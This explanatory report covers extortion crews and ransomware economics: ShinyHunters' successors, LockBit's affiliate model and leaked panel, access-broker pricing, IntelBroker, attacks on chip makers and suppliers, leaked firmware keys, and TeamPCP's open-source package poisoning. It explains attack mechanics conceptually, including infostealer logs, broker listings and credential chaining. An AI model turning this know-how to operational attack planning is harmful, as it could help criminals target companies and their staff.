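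The ShinyHunters leak site went offline on 30 September. In mid-November a new site called Inception began naming victims. Markovic's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026) reports Okta's conclusion that a set of attackers who used to supply ShinyHunters had very likely moved there. Inception denied any connection. ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026) describes how its callers direct employees to fake "legal" login pages that imitate their employer's. A week later another site announced the return of ShinyHunters. Messages on it carried the group's old digital signatures, but many people may hold the keys needed to make them, and Ofonagoro's *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (2026) treats the claim as unverified. The arrests seem to have kept the ShinyHunters name out of use for about two months, and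 to have stopped some of the people behind it for less time than that.

### What AI and chip companies lost

The confirmed losses at AI companies consist mostly of contact details. Google lost business contacts from its Salesforce account, and OpenAI lost some data in November 2025 through Mixpanel, a company that analysed how visitors used OpenAI's website for developers. Attackers had deceived a Mixpanel employee with a text message. The stolen data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some people who used OpenAI's models through its developer platform, but no passwords, keys or conversations with the models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Attackers can use such lists to find people who work with a company's technology and choose whom to call and deceive next.

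Companies that supply AI developers have been targets for longer. The databases that ShinyHunters released in 2020 included one with 5.8 million user records from Appen, which pays people around the world to label training data. Telus, which received the $65 million demand, has a division that does similar work. ShinyHunters claimed to have taken more than a petabyte of data from Telus, reportedly including source code and information about more than two dozen other companies. It is not publicly known whether this included any AI developer's training data.

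Source code has appeared less often. The clearest case dates from May 2020, when ShinyHunters claimed to have copied more than 500 gigabytes from Microsoft's private code repositories. The group published about one gigabyte, which experts judged genuine after initial doubts. None of the thefts from Snowflake or Salesforce customers is known to have exposed model weights or chip designs, which companies normally keep elsewhere.

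The chip designer AMD is the main uncertain case. ShinyHunters named it in March 2026 among the companies whose Salesforce data it claimed to hold, and Inception listed it in November. AMD had not confirmed a breach by 25 November. By 4 December Inception had listed 24 companies and claimed 12.4 terabytes of data from 22 of them, according to IntelFusions' *New crew claims Walmart, Delta and Roche in 3-week spree* (2026). That averages more than 560 gigabytes each, much more than a list of contacts would normally fill. If the figures are accurate, the thieves probably also copied documents and other files, which a stolen single sign-on login could let them reach. But Sekoia found that ShinyHunters' published figures repeatedly exceeded what its victims later confirmed, and Inception's may too.

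## LockBit, its affiliates and the brokers who sell access

LockBit rents ransomware to attackers, who usually steal a victim's data and then encrypt its systems, whereas ShinyHunters and its imitators mostly steal data and leave the systems running. The service first appeared in September 2019, and in 2022 it was reportedly the most widely deployed ransomware in the world, according to *Inside LockBit*. Police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, and a hacker leaked one of its databases in May 2025. The exposed data shows that most of its attackers made no money.

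### How LockBit divides the work and the ransom

US prosecutors accuse Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian from Voronezh, of creating LockBit and running it under the name LockBitSupp. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, he recruited affiliates and maintained their control panel and the leak site. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, describes how LockBit's administrator gave interviews and paid people $1,000 to get a tattoo of the logo. Stunts like this kept the name visible to potential recruits.

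Most ransomware services collect the ransom and pass on the affiliate's share, so affiliates have to trust the service not to cheat them. LockBit let affiliates set the price and take the payment in their own cryptocurrency wallets, then send back 20%. LockBit could risk this because only the administrator had the tool that decrypted a victim's files, and he released it after the commission arrived. He would have had less leverage over an affiliate whose victim paid only to keep data private, since that victim didn't need the tool.

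The affiliate entered the victim's website and estimated revenue into the control panel and generated a copy of the ransomware for that victim. After the ransomware encrypted the files, the victim found a note with a link to a private chat. The affiliate named a price there, and the victim could send a few encrypted files to check that LockBit could restore them. Only the administrator could decrypt these files, which sometimes took until the next day. If the victim agreed to pay, the affiliate supplied a Bitcoin address, sent LockBit its share within about 24 hours, and waited for the administrator to join the chat with the full decryption tool.

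*Inside LockBit* finds the same stages recurring in 51 leaked negotiations, which suggests that affiliates followed a common script. For example, they insisted that the price was final and that a quick deal was better for the victim.

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports numerous cases in which victims paid but the decryption tool failed and nobody helped them. LockBit also did not routinely delete stolen data after a payment, although it had promised to. Nor did it reliably enforce its own rules. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised, supplied the decryption tool for free and announced that the affiliate responsible had been expelled. Police found that the affiliate had stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

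### What the seized and leaked records show

In Operation Cronos, police from several countries took over LockBit's leak site and 34 of its servers on 20 February 2024. They found that affiliates had used the service to build more than 7,000 attacks since June 2022, and that at least 2,110 victims had negotiated to some degree. In May the United States, Britain and Australia publicly identified Khoroshev and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest, the same amount he had once offered to anyone who could identify him.

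The US indictment alleges that LockBit attacked more than 2,500 victims and collected at least $500 million, of which Khoroshev received at least $100 million. No court has tested these figures. Prosecutors also say that after the takedown he offered police his services if they told him who his competitors were.

LockBit tried to recover in December 2024 by opening a simpler "lite" panel to anyone who paid $777. Affiliates had previously paid thousands to join. On 7 May 2025, exactly a year after police named Khoroshev, someone replaced the panel's pages with the message "Don't do crime" and published its database, which covered just over four months. The security company Trellix at first questioned whether the data were genuine, but Gray and colleagues matched commission payments in the database to transactions on the Bitcoin blockchain.

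| | Police records, to February 2024 | Leaked panel, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates or user accounts | 194 | 75 |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Appear to have received a ransom | 80 | 10 |

The share of LockBit affiliates who built attacks and were paid fell from 54% to 19%. Gray and colleagues report a larger fall in the success rate, from 54% to 11.5%, but their second figure is the number of paying victims divided by the number of successful builds. Even the fall to 19% may overstate the damage from the takedown, because the later affiliates had only four months to earn anything.

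The newcomers were less experienced. LockBit had labelled 62 of the 75 accounts "newbie", and some members chose passwords such as "Lockbit123", which the panel stored unencrypted. Judging by their usernames, at least seven members had come from the old service.

Gray and colleagues confirmed 118 victims, of whom 81 negotiated and 18 paid. The payments totaled $2.46 million, of which one victim paid about $2.1 million and the other 17 paid an average of roughly $21,000. The database ends in the middle of the negotiation over the large payment, so the researchers inferred that payment from blockchain records. LockBit collected $466,000 in commissions over the whole period, whereas a 20% share of the other 17 payments would have been about $70,000. The total was a good income for one administrator, even though most of his affiliates earned nothing.

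LockBit's administrator dismissed the leaked panel as an insignificant part of the business. He had reason to play down the leak, but he may have kept better affiliates on another system. Other evidence points to decline. The National Crime Agency counted 69 active affiliates in the months after the takedown, and monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73%. LockBit hid some of the decline by relisting old victims and claiming attacks made with other groups' ransomware.

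### How brokers find and price access

Affiliates who rent ransomware still need a way into a company's network. Some find their own way in, and others buy access from an initial access broker. Brokers get in through phishing, unpatched flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and passwords from earlier breaches, according to the security company ZeroFox.

Infostealer malware supplies many of the passwords. Each infected computer produces a log, which contains saved passwords, login cookies and the addresses of the sites they open. Criminals sell these logs in bulk, and a broker can search them for companies' remote-login pages. If the infected computer is an employee's own, as was probably the case at Uber, the company's security staff cannot scan it.

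The broker then advertises the access on a criminal forum. *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), a ZeroFox brief, explains that a listing may give the victim's location and estimated revenue, and the level of privilege being sold. Some listings also state how many computers are on the network and which security products protect them, according to Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report*. Revenue affects the price most because it indicates how large a ransom the victim could afford.

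*Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, covers the largest recent sample, 530 sale threads posted on five forums in the second half of 2025. The most common offer was a remote-desktop login, which lets someone use a company's Windows computer from elsewhere. Logins to virtual private networks (VPNs), through which staff connect to a company's internal systems, came second. Of the listings that gave a privilege level, 43% offered an ordinary account on the Windows network and 32% an administrator's account. An administrator's account is worth more because the buyer doesn't have to work to gain wider access, a step during which an intruder is likely to be noticed.

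Published averages for the price of access differ enormously.

| Source | What it covers | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, earlier study | Three forums, second half of 2024 | About $2,700 |
| Rapid7 | Five forums, second half of 2025 | $113,275 |
| Rapid7 | The RAMP forum alone, second half of 2025 | Almost $6,400 |
| SANS Institute | Criminal markets, 2025 | $671 |
| Darkweb IQ | Access to victims, 2026 | $439 |

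Most of the one-year rise of about 4,000% that Rapid7 reports, to $113,275, probably comes from a change in the sample. Rapid7 had added two forums, including DarkForums, which almost anyone can join and where sellers asked for extremely high sums. On the forums it had already studied, prices rose sixfold on one and halved on another. These are asking prices, and nobody knows how many of the sellers got them. RAMP admitted members by invitation, so its average is more believable, although two sellers posted 79% of the threads there.

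A few expensive listings also raise the lower averages. In the 2024 sample, 39% of offers cost between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, puts the 2025 average in the same range. The Record reported that the security firm Darkweb IQ found its average had fallen from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 and described an oversupply. A few hundred dollars therefore seems a fair estimate for ordinary access, and several thousand for good access to a large company.

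Brokers earn little compared with the attackers they supply. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to them in its latest annual count, up from about $1 million in 2020. Chainalysis cannot see every payment, and some brokers, like Aleksei Volkov, also take a share of the ransom.

### From a stolen password to a ransom

Suppose malware copies a VPN password from the home computer of an engineer at a small software supplier. A broker buys the log containing the password for $10, finds that it still works, and advertises access to the supplier's network without naming the supplier. An affiliate who has just paid $777 to join LockBit buys the access for $671. The affiliate gets into the network, copies the supplier's files, encrypts its servers and demands $50,000. After a week of haggling, the supplier pays $20,000, close to the average for the smaller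 payments in the leaked database.

| Who | Receives | Pays out | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of the log | $10 | – | $10 |
| Broker | $671 | $10 | $661 |
| Affiliate | $20,000 | $5,448 | $14,552 |
| LockBit | $4,777 | – | $4,777 |

The victim and the log price in this example are invented, and most attacks end worse for the affiliate. Only 18 of the 118 victims in the leaked database paid. At that rate, an affiliate attacking companies of this size could expect about $2,400 per victim after LockBit's commission. That would cover access at $671 but not at the RAMP average of $6,400. The estimate also excludes money spent on access that never leads to a successful attack. Anyone who buys expensive access therefore needs a victim who can pay far more than $20,000, which is why brokers include the victim's revenue in their listings.

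The seller of the log and the broker are much less likely to earn nothing, because they get paid before anyone sends a ransom note. If a company replaces the stolen password before the broker tests it, the log is worthless. Once the broker has sold the access, the company has to find an intruder who is already inside its network.

### IntelBroker, AMD and Cisco

Some thieves sell a company's data instead of selling access or demanding a ransom. IntelBroker, one of the best-known sellers on BreachForums, offered data from several technology companies in 2024 and was listed as the forum's owner from that August.

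In June 2024 IntelBroker advertised data from the chip designer AMD. According to SecurityWeek, the data supposedly included details of future products, source code, firmware, financial documents and databases of customers and employees. AMD confirmed much less, saying it believed someone had accessed "a limited amount of information" about specifications for assembling certain products, on an outside vendor's site. AMD expected no material effect on its business, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD provides update on data breach* points out that the company did not directly deny losing customer or employee data.

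On 25 August IntelBroker offered a second set of AMD data under the title "internal communications" (heise online's *Alleged new data leak at AMD*). The sellers said it contained login details and support-case records from several internal systems, including AMD's Okta login service, according to ChannelE2E's *Attackers Steal, Sell AMD's Internal Communications*. AMD had not responded when these reports appeared.

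A later FBI complaint, published by the US Department of Justice as *United States of America v. Kai West*, describes an IntelBroker post with the same date and title. It calls the company only "Victim-4", but given the match, this is very probably AMD. Staff there told the FBI that the sample was genuine and that another company had been storing the data. If Victim-4 is AMD, it lost data through outside companies twice in three months. The complaint does not say that the thieves obtained any chip designs.

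In October IntelBroker claimed to have broken into Cisco and taken source code, credentials and encryption keys. Cisco investigated and said nobody had breached its systems. The files came from DevHub, a public site where Cisco shares software and code with customers. Most were already public, but Cisco had not meant to release some of them. According to *No need to hack when it's leaking* (2024), IntelBroker later gave much the same account, writing that Cisco had accidentally left DevHub open.

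IntelBroker claimed to have taken 4.5 terabytes of data from Cisco and published 2.9 gigabytes in December. It later released about 4 gigabytes more, which Cisco confirmed was genuine (SecurityWeek's *Cisco Confirms Authenticity of Data After Second Leak*). The two releases total less than 0.2% of the claimed amount. An accidental exposure can still be serious if the files contain working keys, but obtaining files this way is weak evidence that IntelBroker could have broken into a well-defended network.

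French police arrested Kai West, a British man, in February 2025. That June, American prosecutors charged him, alleging that he was the hacker IntelBroker, and asked France to extradite him. The US Department of Justice's *Serial Hacker “IntelBroker” Charged For Causing $25 Million In Damages To Victims* puts the number of victims at more than 40. Computer Weekly also links him to thefts from the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the health-insurance marketplace DC Health Link, though none of these accusations has been proven.

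The complaint suggests that the stolen data earned far less than it caused in damage. IntelBroker offered data in 158 threads, but in 117 of them gave it away or asked only for forum credits. The FBI agent who wrote the complaint believes that giving data away builds a reputation and lets a thief charge more later. Sixteen posts named prices totaling about $2.5 million, but the complaint does not establish how much buyers paid.

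One undercover officer bought the health-insurance records of 56,415 people for about $1,000, less than two cents each. Another paid $250 for a key to a company's data service and three administrator logins. The company later said anyone could get the same key by registering. The administrator names seemed genuine, but the password supplied with them was the software's default.

That $250 purchase helped identify West. IntelBroker normally took Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transactions, but agreed to take Bitcoin. The FBI traced the Bitcoin wallet to an account opened with West's driving licence. Investigators also found that his email account had been used to watch YouTube videos about a minute before IntelBroker posted them on the forum.

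### Whether affiliates look for technology companies

Information technology made up 10.8% of the access offers in Rapid7's sample, behind government at 14.2% and retail at 13.1%. A year earlier, financial services and IT had led. Rapid7 attributes the change largely to its addition of DarkForums, where many sellers offer access to governments. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which forums the researchers watch, and they cover brokers' offers, not affiliates' attacks.

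LockBit's records fit the view that affiliates mostly attack whichever companies they can. The control panel had fields for a victim's website and revenue, and its users attacked companies of whatever size they could reach. An affiliate can still choose among brokers' listings, and an IT supplier is more attractive because its systems may give access to its customers' systems. LockBit's best-known claim against a chip company, its 2023 demand to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, was based on data from a supplier.

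Sorting victims by revenue gives AI start-ups some accidental protection. A young company may own a model that was expensive to train but have modest sales, so a broker's listing would make it look like a poor target. The protection disappears once the company becomes famous or a buyer recognises it from the description. That buyer could then buy access to a very valuable network for the price of an ordinary one.

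Affiliates could still rent ransomware after LockBit declined. LockBit released a new version in September 2025, but Qilin, one of that year's dominant services, let affiliates keep at least as large a share of the ransom, so an experienced attacker had little reason to stay with a damaged brand. ShinyHunters used no ransomware in most of its 2026 extortion. Meanwhile, the access that brokers sell had become cheaper, and an affiliate who changes services can keep buying from the same brokers.

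## Ransomware and data leaks at chip companies and their suppliers

LockBit's 2023 demand to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, relied on data from one of its suppliers. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines from firms such as Applied Materials. Other companies supply parts for those machines, test the finished chips or assemble them into servers. Criminals have attacked companies at nearly all of these stages.

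A company whose factory is stopped by ransomware loses money every hour until the machines restart, and its customers may simply get their orders late. Production continues if a crew leaks designs or signing keys, but the company can't get the files back.

### What it costs to stop a chip factory

TSMC's August 2018 outage is the best public measure of what a stoppage costs, although no extortion crew targeted TSMC. A variant of WannaCry, ransomware that had spread around the world the year before, halted its production for two days, SecurityWeek reported. WannaCry copies itself between computers without anyone directing it. A supplier had installed infected software on some of TSMC's machines without scanning it, according to ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry*. Seventeen months earlier, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that WannaCry exploits, but factories often postpone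 such updates because installing one means stopping a machine and then checking that it still works precisely enough.

TSMC (2018) first estimated that the outage would reduce its third-quarter revenue by about 3%. A day later it lowered the estimate to 2%, or as much as $170 million, according to Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018). TSMC was selling about $92 million of chips a day, so the lower estimate was close to two days' sales.

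TSMC expected to recover most of that revenue in the fourth quarter, when it would deliver the delayed orders. It expected a smaller loss of about one percentage point of gross margin, or roughly $85 million on that quarter's sales. It later recorded a loss of about NT$2.6 billion, almost the same amount.

The same outage would cost far more now. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025 (Greig, 2026, *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider*). At that rate, two days without production would delay about $670 million in sales.

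### MKS, Applied Materials and Microchip

MKS Instruments, an American company, makes lasers and the vacuum and power systems that go inside chipmaking machines. It discovered a ransomware attack on 3 February 2023. The attack disrupted its order processing, shipping and customer service, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and forced it to suspend part of its manufacturing. Within a month it also faced a class-action lawsuit in California.

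MKS Instruments (2023) had expected revenue of about $1 billion in the first quarter and warned that the attack would cut this by at least $200 million. Actual revenue was $794 million, then returned to about $1 billion in the second quarter. MKS had expected to make up most of the missing sales by the end of June, so the second-quarter figure probably includes late deliveries. Demand for chipmaking equipment was weak that year, so it is hard to tell how many orders MKS permanently lost because of the attack.

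In February 2023, before MKS had estimated its own losses, Applied Materials warned that a breach at a supplier would reduce its sales that quarter by $250 million. Applied, one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines, did not name the supplier, but BNN Bloomberg linked the warning to MKS. Applied was only one of MKS's customers, yet it expected to miss more sales than MKS did. This can happen because a machine worth millions of dollars can't ship without a much cheaper part. Adding the two figures would double-count some losses, because some of the parts that MKS failed to sell were the ones missing from Applied's machines.

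Applied expected to recover the revenue later. Its sales for the quarter were about $6.6 billion, above its forecast of $6.4 billion, which had already allowed for the missing $250 million. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already owned, so a delay like this one mainly postpones new production lines.

Microchip Technology, an American company that makes small control chips for cars and industrial equipment, noticed suspicious activity on 17 August 2024. Three days later Microchip Technology (2024) told investors that some of its factories were running below normal levels and that it was struggling to fulfill orders. It resumed operations within days. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company later put the cost at $21.4 million and that its finance chief attributed most of it to underused factories. A chip factory costs nearly as much to run at low output as at normal output,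 because the equipment and most of the staff are still there.

The attack came during a slump. Net income for the quarter was $78.4 million, down from $666.6 million a year earlier, according to an earnings release from Microchip Technology (2024). When demand is weak, a chipmaker can often fill orders from stock while its factories recover, so the same attack would probably have cost Microchip more in a boom.

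The ransomware group Play claimed the attack on Microchip Technology and said it had stolen a 4-gigabyte archive. SC Media's *Ransomware attack costs Microchip Technology over $21M* reports that Microchip confirmed the theft of employees' contact details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords).

| Company | Reported effect | Share of the quarter's expected or actual sales |
|---|---|---|
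| TSMC, 2018 | Up to $170 million in delayed sales | 2% |
| MKS Instruments, 2023 | At least $200 million in delayed or lost sales | 20% |
| Applied Materials, 2023 | $250 million in delayed sales | About 4% |
| Microchip Technology, 2024 | $21.4 million in extra costs | About 2% |

### Stolen settings, passwords and designs

In 2023, attackers tried to extort TSMC after breaking into Kinmax, a Taiwanese company that sets up IT equipment for TSMC and others. A LockBit affiliate named TSMC on the group's leak site, demanded $70 million, and threatened to publish passwords and ways into TSMC's network. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hackerek törték fel a TSMC felhőszolgáltatóját* (2026) gives the same figure in its account of a later breach. Kinmax said the intruders had reached a test environment where it prepared systems for customers, and had mostly taken default installation settings. TSMC said it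 had lost no customer information, and it stopped exchanging data with Kinmax.

The affiliate's $70 million demand was nearly as much as TSMC had lost when its factories stopped for two days. Installation settings can help an intruder, especially if a customer never changes the default passwords, but changing them would cost TSMC far less than the ransom. The affiliate seems to have based its price on TSMC's wealth rather than on the files' value to TSMC. There is no sign that TSMC paid.

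Almost all the details of AMD's alleged 2022 breach come from RansomHouse, a group that steals data without encrypting it. In June of that year, the group said it had more than 450 "Gb" of data from AMD. "Gb" literally means gigabits, which would make the total about 56 gigabytes, but the group may have meant gigabytes. It mocked AMD employees for using passwords such as "password" and "123456", and said it had not contacted AMD for a ransom because selling the data would be less trouble. AMD said it was investigating and did not publicly confirm what the group had taken.

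Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, confirmed that an intruder got into some of its servers in March 2024. The operators of a leak site called Dunghill then published samples and claimed to hold a terabyte of data, including 371 gigabytes of design and product files and 109 gigabytes about customers such as Apple and SpaceX. Nexperia did not confirm those amounts. If they are accurate, this is one of the largest known thefts of chip designs by an extortion crew. But Nexperia makes simple, cheap components such as diodes and transistors, so a competitor might learn something from its manufacturing instructions or prices, but not how to build an AI chip.

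### What a leaked firmware key allows

Firmware is software that is stored on a computer's circuit board and runs before the operating system. Many computers with Intel processors check it using a feature called Boot Guard. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys and signs its firmware with the private one, which it keeps secret. The manufacturer also burns a fingerprint of the public key into the computer's chips at the factory by blowing fuses. Every time the computer starts, it compares the public key stored with the firmware against this fingerprint, then uses the key to check the signature. If someone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches.

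Anyone with the private key can sign altered firmware that passes both checks. Malicious firmware runs before any security software and can hide from it. It also remains after the owner reinstalls Windows or replaces the disk.

In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message claimed to have stolen about 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and reportedly demanded $4 million. MSI confirmed an attack, and the group began publishing files. The security company Binarly found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and keys for Intel's Boot Guard for 116. Intel said that computer manufacturers create their own Boot Guard keys, so the thieves had not obtained Intel's signing keys. But Binarly said some of the leaked keys also affected devices from other manufacturers, including Lenovo and Supermicro.

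MSI can use new Boot Guard keys in new products, but it can't change the key fingerprint in a computer it has already sold, because the fingerprint is stored in fuses that can't be restored once blown. That computer would reject an update signed with a new key, and only replacing its circuit board would fully fix the problem. The other firmware-signing keys should be easier to replace, since an update can make a computer reject the old key, but many owners never update their firmware.

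Most other stolen keys cause less trouble. Windows can block a stolen code-signing certificate, like the ones Lapsus$ took from Nvidia, although this may also disable genuine software. HardverFokusz.hu reported that in October 2026 attackers obtained SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote computers, belonging to customers of Nvidia's developer platform Brev. A customer can replace an SSH key in minutes.

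An attacker who has a firmware key must still write the altered firmware to the circuit board, which usually takes physical access, administrator rights or an owner who installs a fake update. An extortion crew with administrator rights can already copy and encrypt everything, so it gains little from hidden firmware. Hidden firmware is much more useful to a spy who wants to keep access for years. No publicly known attack has used the MSI keys, but this kind of attack is hard to detect. Keys for AI servers would be more dangerous than keys for gaming laptops, because an administrator's account at a data centre may have access to thousands of similar machines.

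### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

| Company | What it supplies | What the company confirmed | What only the attackers claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimicron, early 2025 | Circuit boards and the bases on which chips are mounted | Ransomware at a subsidiary in Shenzhen | 377 gigabytes stolen |
| Advantest, February 2026 | Machines that test chips | Ransomware and theft of personal data | – |
| Murata, spring 2026 | Small electronic components | Unauthorised access to data in an internal system | – |
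| Foxconn, May 2026 | Assembly of servers and phones | Attack on some North American factories | 8 terabytes stolen, including customers' designs |
| Tata Electronics, June 2026 | iPhone assembly | A data breach | – |
| TSMC, November 2026 | Chip manufacturing | Theft of employee data from a cloud provider | 6.9 gigabytes stolen |
| Foxconn, November 2026 | Assembly of servers and phones | Break-in on some servers | 55 gigabytes stolen |

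The attack on Advantest could have been the most damaging of these cases for AI, because Advantest is the leading maker of chip-testing machines and chipmakers can't ship untested processors. The company detected the intruders on 15 February and found that they had probably used ransomware (Advantest, 2026). It isolated the affected systems and took others offline as a precaution. By early March, production and shipments were still running and the company expected no material effect on its results, according to Advantest's *IT System Incident Update* (2026).

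At that point Advantest had seen no sign that anyone had published its data, and it was still working out what the attackers had taken. In October, more than seven months after the attack, it began telling people that the hackers had stolen their personal information (Kovacs, 2026, *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack*). The data may include passport numbers and medical and financial details, according to a Japanese news report (三村, 2026, *アドバンテスト、2月のランサムウェアによるサイバー攻撃で個人情報漏洩の恐れ*).

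Murata also needed time to establish what had happened. In April it said that the intruders had entered one of several systems used mainly for sharing information within the company, according to its *Notice Regarding Unauthorized Access to Our IT Environment (Second Update)* (2026).

Foxconn, the largest electronics assembler, was attacked twice in 2026. In May a ransomware group called Nitrogen listed it as a victim and published pictures of documents as proof. The group claimed to have drawings and project files from Nvidia, Intel, Google and other customers, according to *Nitrogen Ransomware claims massive data theft from Foxconn* (Paganini, 2026). Foxconn confirmed that the attack had affected its plant in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (AppleInsider, 2026). According to the security company Secure Blink, Foxconn's factories were returning to normal within three days of Nitrogen's post, but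 the company did not confirm that it had lost customers' data.

If Nitrogen's claim is true, the leak affects Foxconn's customers most, and they could not have prevented it. Server drawings would be more useful to a competitor than personnel files, although they show how to build a machine around a chip, not how to make the chip.

On 29 November another group, WhiteArmor, claimed to have 30,120 Foxconn files, demanded $15 million in Bitcoin and threatened to publish the files on 19 December. Foxconn confirmed that the attackers had got into some servers but said they had not encrypted anything, according to ThreatRoundup's *Foxconn Confirms Breach as WhiteArmor Demands $15 Million* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim* that the company expected no material effect on its operations or finances. WhiteArmor's list is mostly employee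 records but also includes factory access records and bidding data. The bidding data could help a rival assembler undercut Foxconn, so it may be worth more to a buyer than the personal data.

A group called WorldLeaks offered Tata Electronics' internal records for sale weeks before the company confirmed the breach, according to *Apple's global assembly partners hit by wave of ransomware* (Hsiao, 2026). Tata assembles iPhones and does not supply AI chips, but it is building a chip factory and a packaging plant in India.

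TSMC's latest breach again began at another company. On 8 November a hacker offered employee data for 3 bitcoin, or about $200,000. The files reportedly contain about 46,000 employee records, which works out to roughly $4 each. According to Greig, TSMC told investors four days later that the information matched records held by an unnamed cloud provider and that nobody had broken into its own systems. The hacker then released 260 files for free and raised the price to 5 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Hacker Claims to Release 260 Files of TSMC Employee Personal Data* (2026). Since nobody seems to have bought the data, the hacker was probably trying to frighten TSMC into paying.

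### Why suppliers are easier to hit

Suppliers far outnumber leading chipmakers, so opportunistic crews would hit suppliers more often even if every company in the industry had equally good security. A long list of breached suppliers is therefore weak evidence that a typical supplier is badly protected.

There are good reasons to think that many suppliers are easier to attack than large chip companies. TSMC earns enough to pay for a large security team, while a parts maker or assembler with thin profits has less to spend. Assemblers also run many factories in different countries, and an intruder needs only one with an old server or a careless contractor. Attackers were hitting Foxconn's North American sites long before 2026. In 2020 attackers hit its plant in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and demanded about $34 million, and in 2022 LockBit hit another in Tijuana.

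Suppliers also hold valuable files that belong to their customers. In 2021 the ransomware group REvil stole drawings of unreleased Apple laptops from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer of laptops and servers, and demanded $50 million. When Quanta did not pay, REvil tried to extort Apple. A crew that steals from a supplier may therefore be able to threaten both the supplier and its customer, which is usually richer.

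Large customers can demand better security from their suppliers. After its 2018 outage, TSMC helped write an industry standard, SEMI E187, which sets basic security requirements for new chipmaking machines, including malware scans before delivery. The standard addresses the kind of mistake that let WannaCry in. It does much less to protect a supplier's office network or the cloud service that holds its employee records, and most of the confirmed losses in 2026 were of personal data.

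Extortion crews can also breach the biggest companies, as Lapsus$ did when it stole data from Nvidia and Samsung. But no crew is known to have stopped production at TSMC or at Samsung's chip plants.

### Whether any attack delayed AI chips or helped a rival copy one

No public evidence shows that an extortion crew has measurably delayed AI chips. The attack on MKS came closest, because it held up chipmaking machines just as demand for AI was rising rapidly. In 2023, however, TSMC blamed the shortage of AI chips on its limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Applied's late deliveries could have slowed some factory expansions by weeks, but nobody has shown that this reduced the supply of AI chips. Advantest kept shipping in 2026, Foxconn's factories recovered within days, and Microchip does not make AI processors.

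If packaging limits how many AI chips the industry can make, a factory that produces the silicon can stop for a few days and catch up without reducing the final number. A stoppage at a packaging plant already running at full capacity would reduce output because the plant could not catch up. Losing one week there would cut a year's production by about 2%. Past attacks may have done little damage partly because none of them stopped the step that limits output.

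There is no public case of a rival copying an AI chip from files that an extortion crew stole. The files alone would not be enough, because an advanced design is fitted to one manufacturer's process. A company that can't buy from TSMC would have to adapt the design to its own factories, which may be unable to make it at all. Much of what a rival would need is also engineers' unwritten practical knowledge. TSMC's best-known recent loss of secrets involved insiders. Greig reports that in 2025 the company fired two employees it suspected of stealing advanced technology and trying to share it.

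Spies are the other serious threat to chip designs. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had access to the chipmaker NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020 and took chip designs. They never asked for a ransom. Extortion crews could help spies by accident, since anyone can download what the crews publish. For example, if Nitrogen had already put Foxconn's server drawings on its leak site, a state that wanted them would not need to break in.

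## TeamPCP, Mercor and Mistral AI, 2026

In 2026 a group called TeamPCP broke into AI companies by corrupting free software that their programmers install. This is a software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches many victims at once through software or a service they all use. TeamPCP ran its own malware on its victims' computers, unlike the Salesloft Drift thieves, who used tokens that a supplier already held.

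TeamPCP became prominent in late 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which describes the group's attacks as the longest-running series of their kind. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, called the group a community of skilled individuals with one central figure, rather than a structured crew. Its members shared a chat server with other extortion crews, including Fulcrumsec, which claimed an attack on Avnet, a large distributor of electronic components.

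### How one stolen credential leads to the next

Programmers build on open-source packages, free pieces of code that anyone can read and reuse. They download these packages from public registries, such as npm for the JavaScript language and PyPI for Python. One application may depend on hundreds of packages, and the automated systems that build it often fetch the newest versions without anyone checking them.

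A package's maintainer needs a publishing credential to release a new version, often a token stored on a laptop or in an automated release system. The registry checks the credential but doesn't normally have a person review the code before others can install it. Anyone who steals the credential can therefore publish a version containing malware.

The malware runs when someone installs the package or starts a program that uses it, and it copies the passwords, cloud keys and tokens it finds on that computer. Some of the people who install the package maintain packages of their own, so the attacker gets their publishing credentials too. The attacker then corrupts those packages and repeats the process with the people who install them, without having to phone a help desk or build a fake login page.

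MFA does little to prevent this, because a release system's credentials, like the Drift tokens, work without a second proof.

### Trivy and LiteLLM

In March 2026 TeamPCP corrupted Trivy, a tool from the Israeli company Aqua that scans software for security flaws. Many companies run such scanners inside their build systems, where malware can reach the keys those systems use. TeamPCP's leader later said "a good partner" had shown the group how to get in, according to Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026). Someone outside the group may therefore have provided the first step in the chain.

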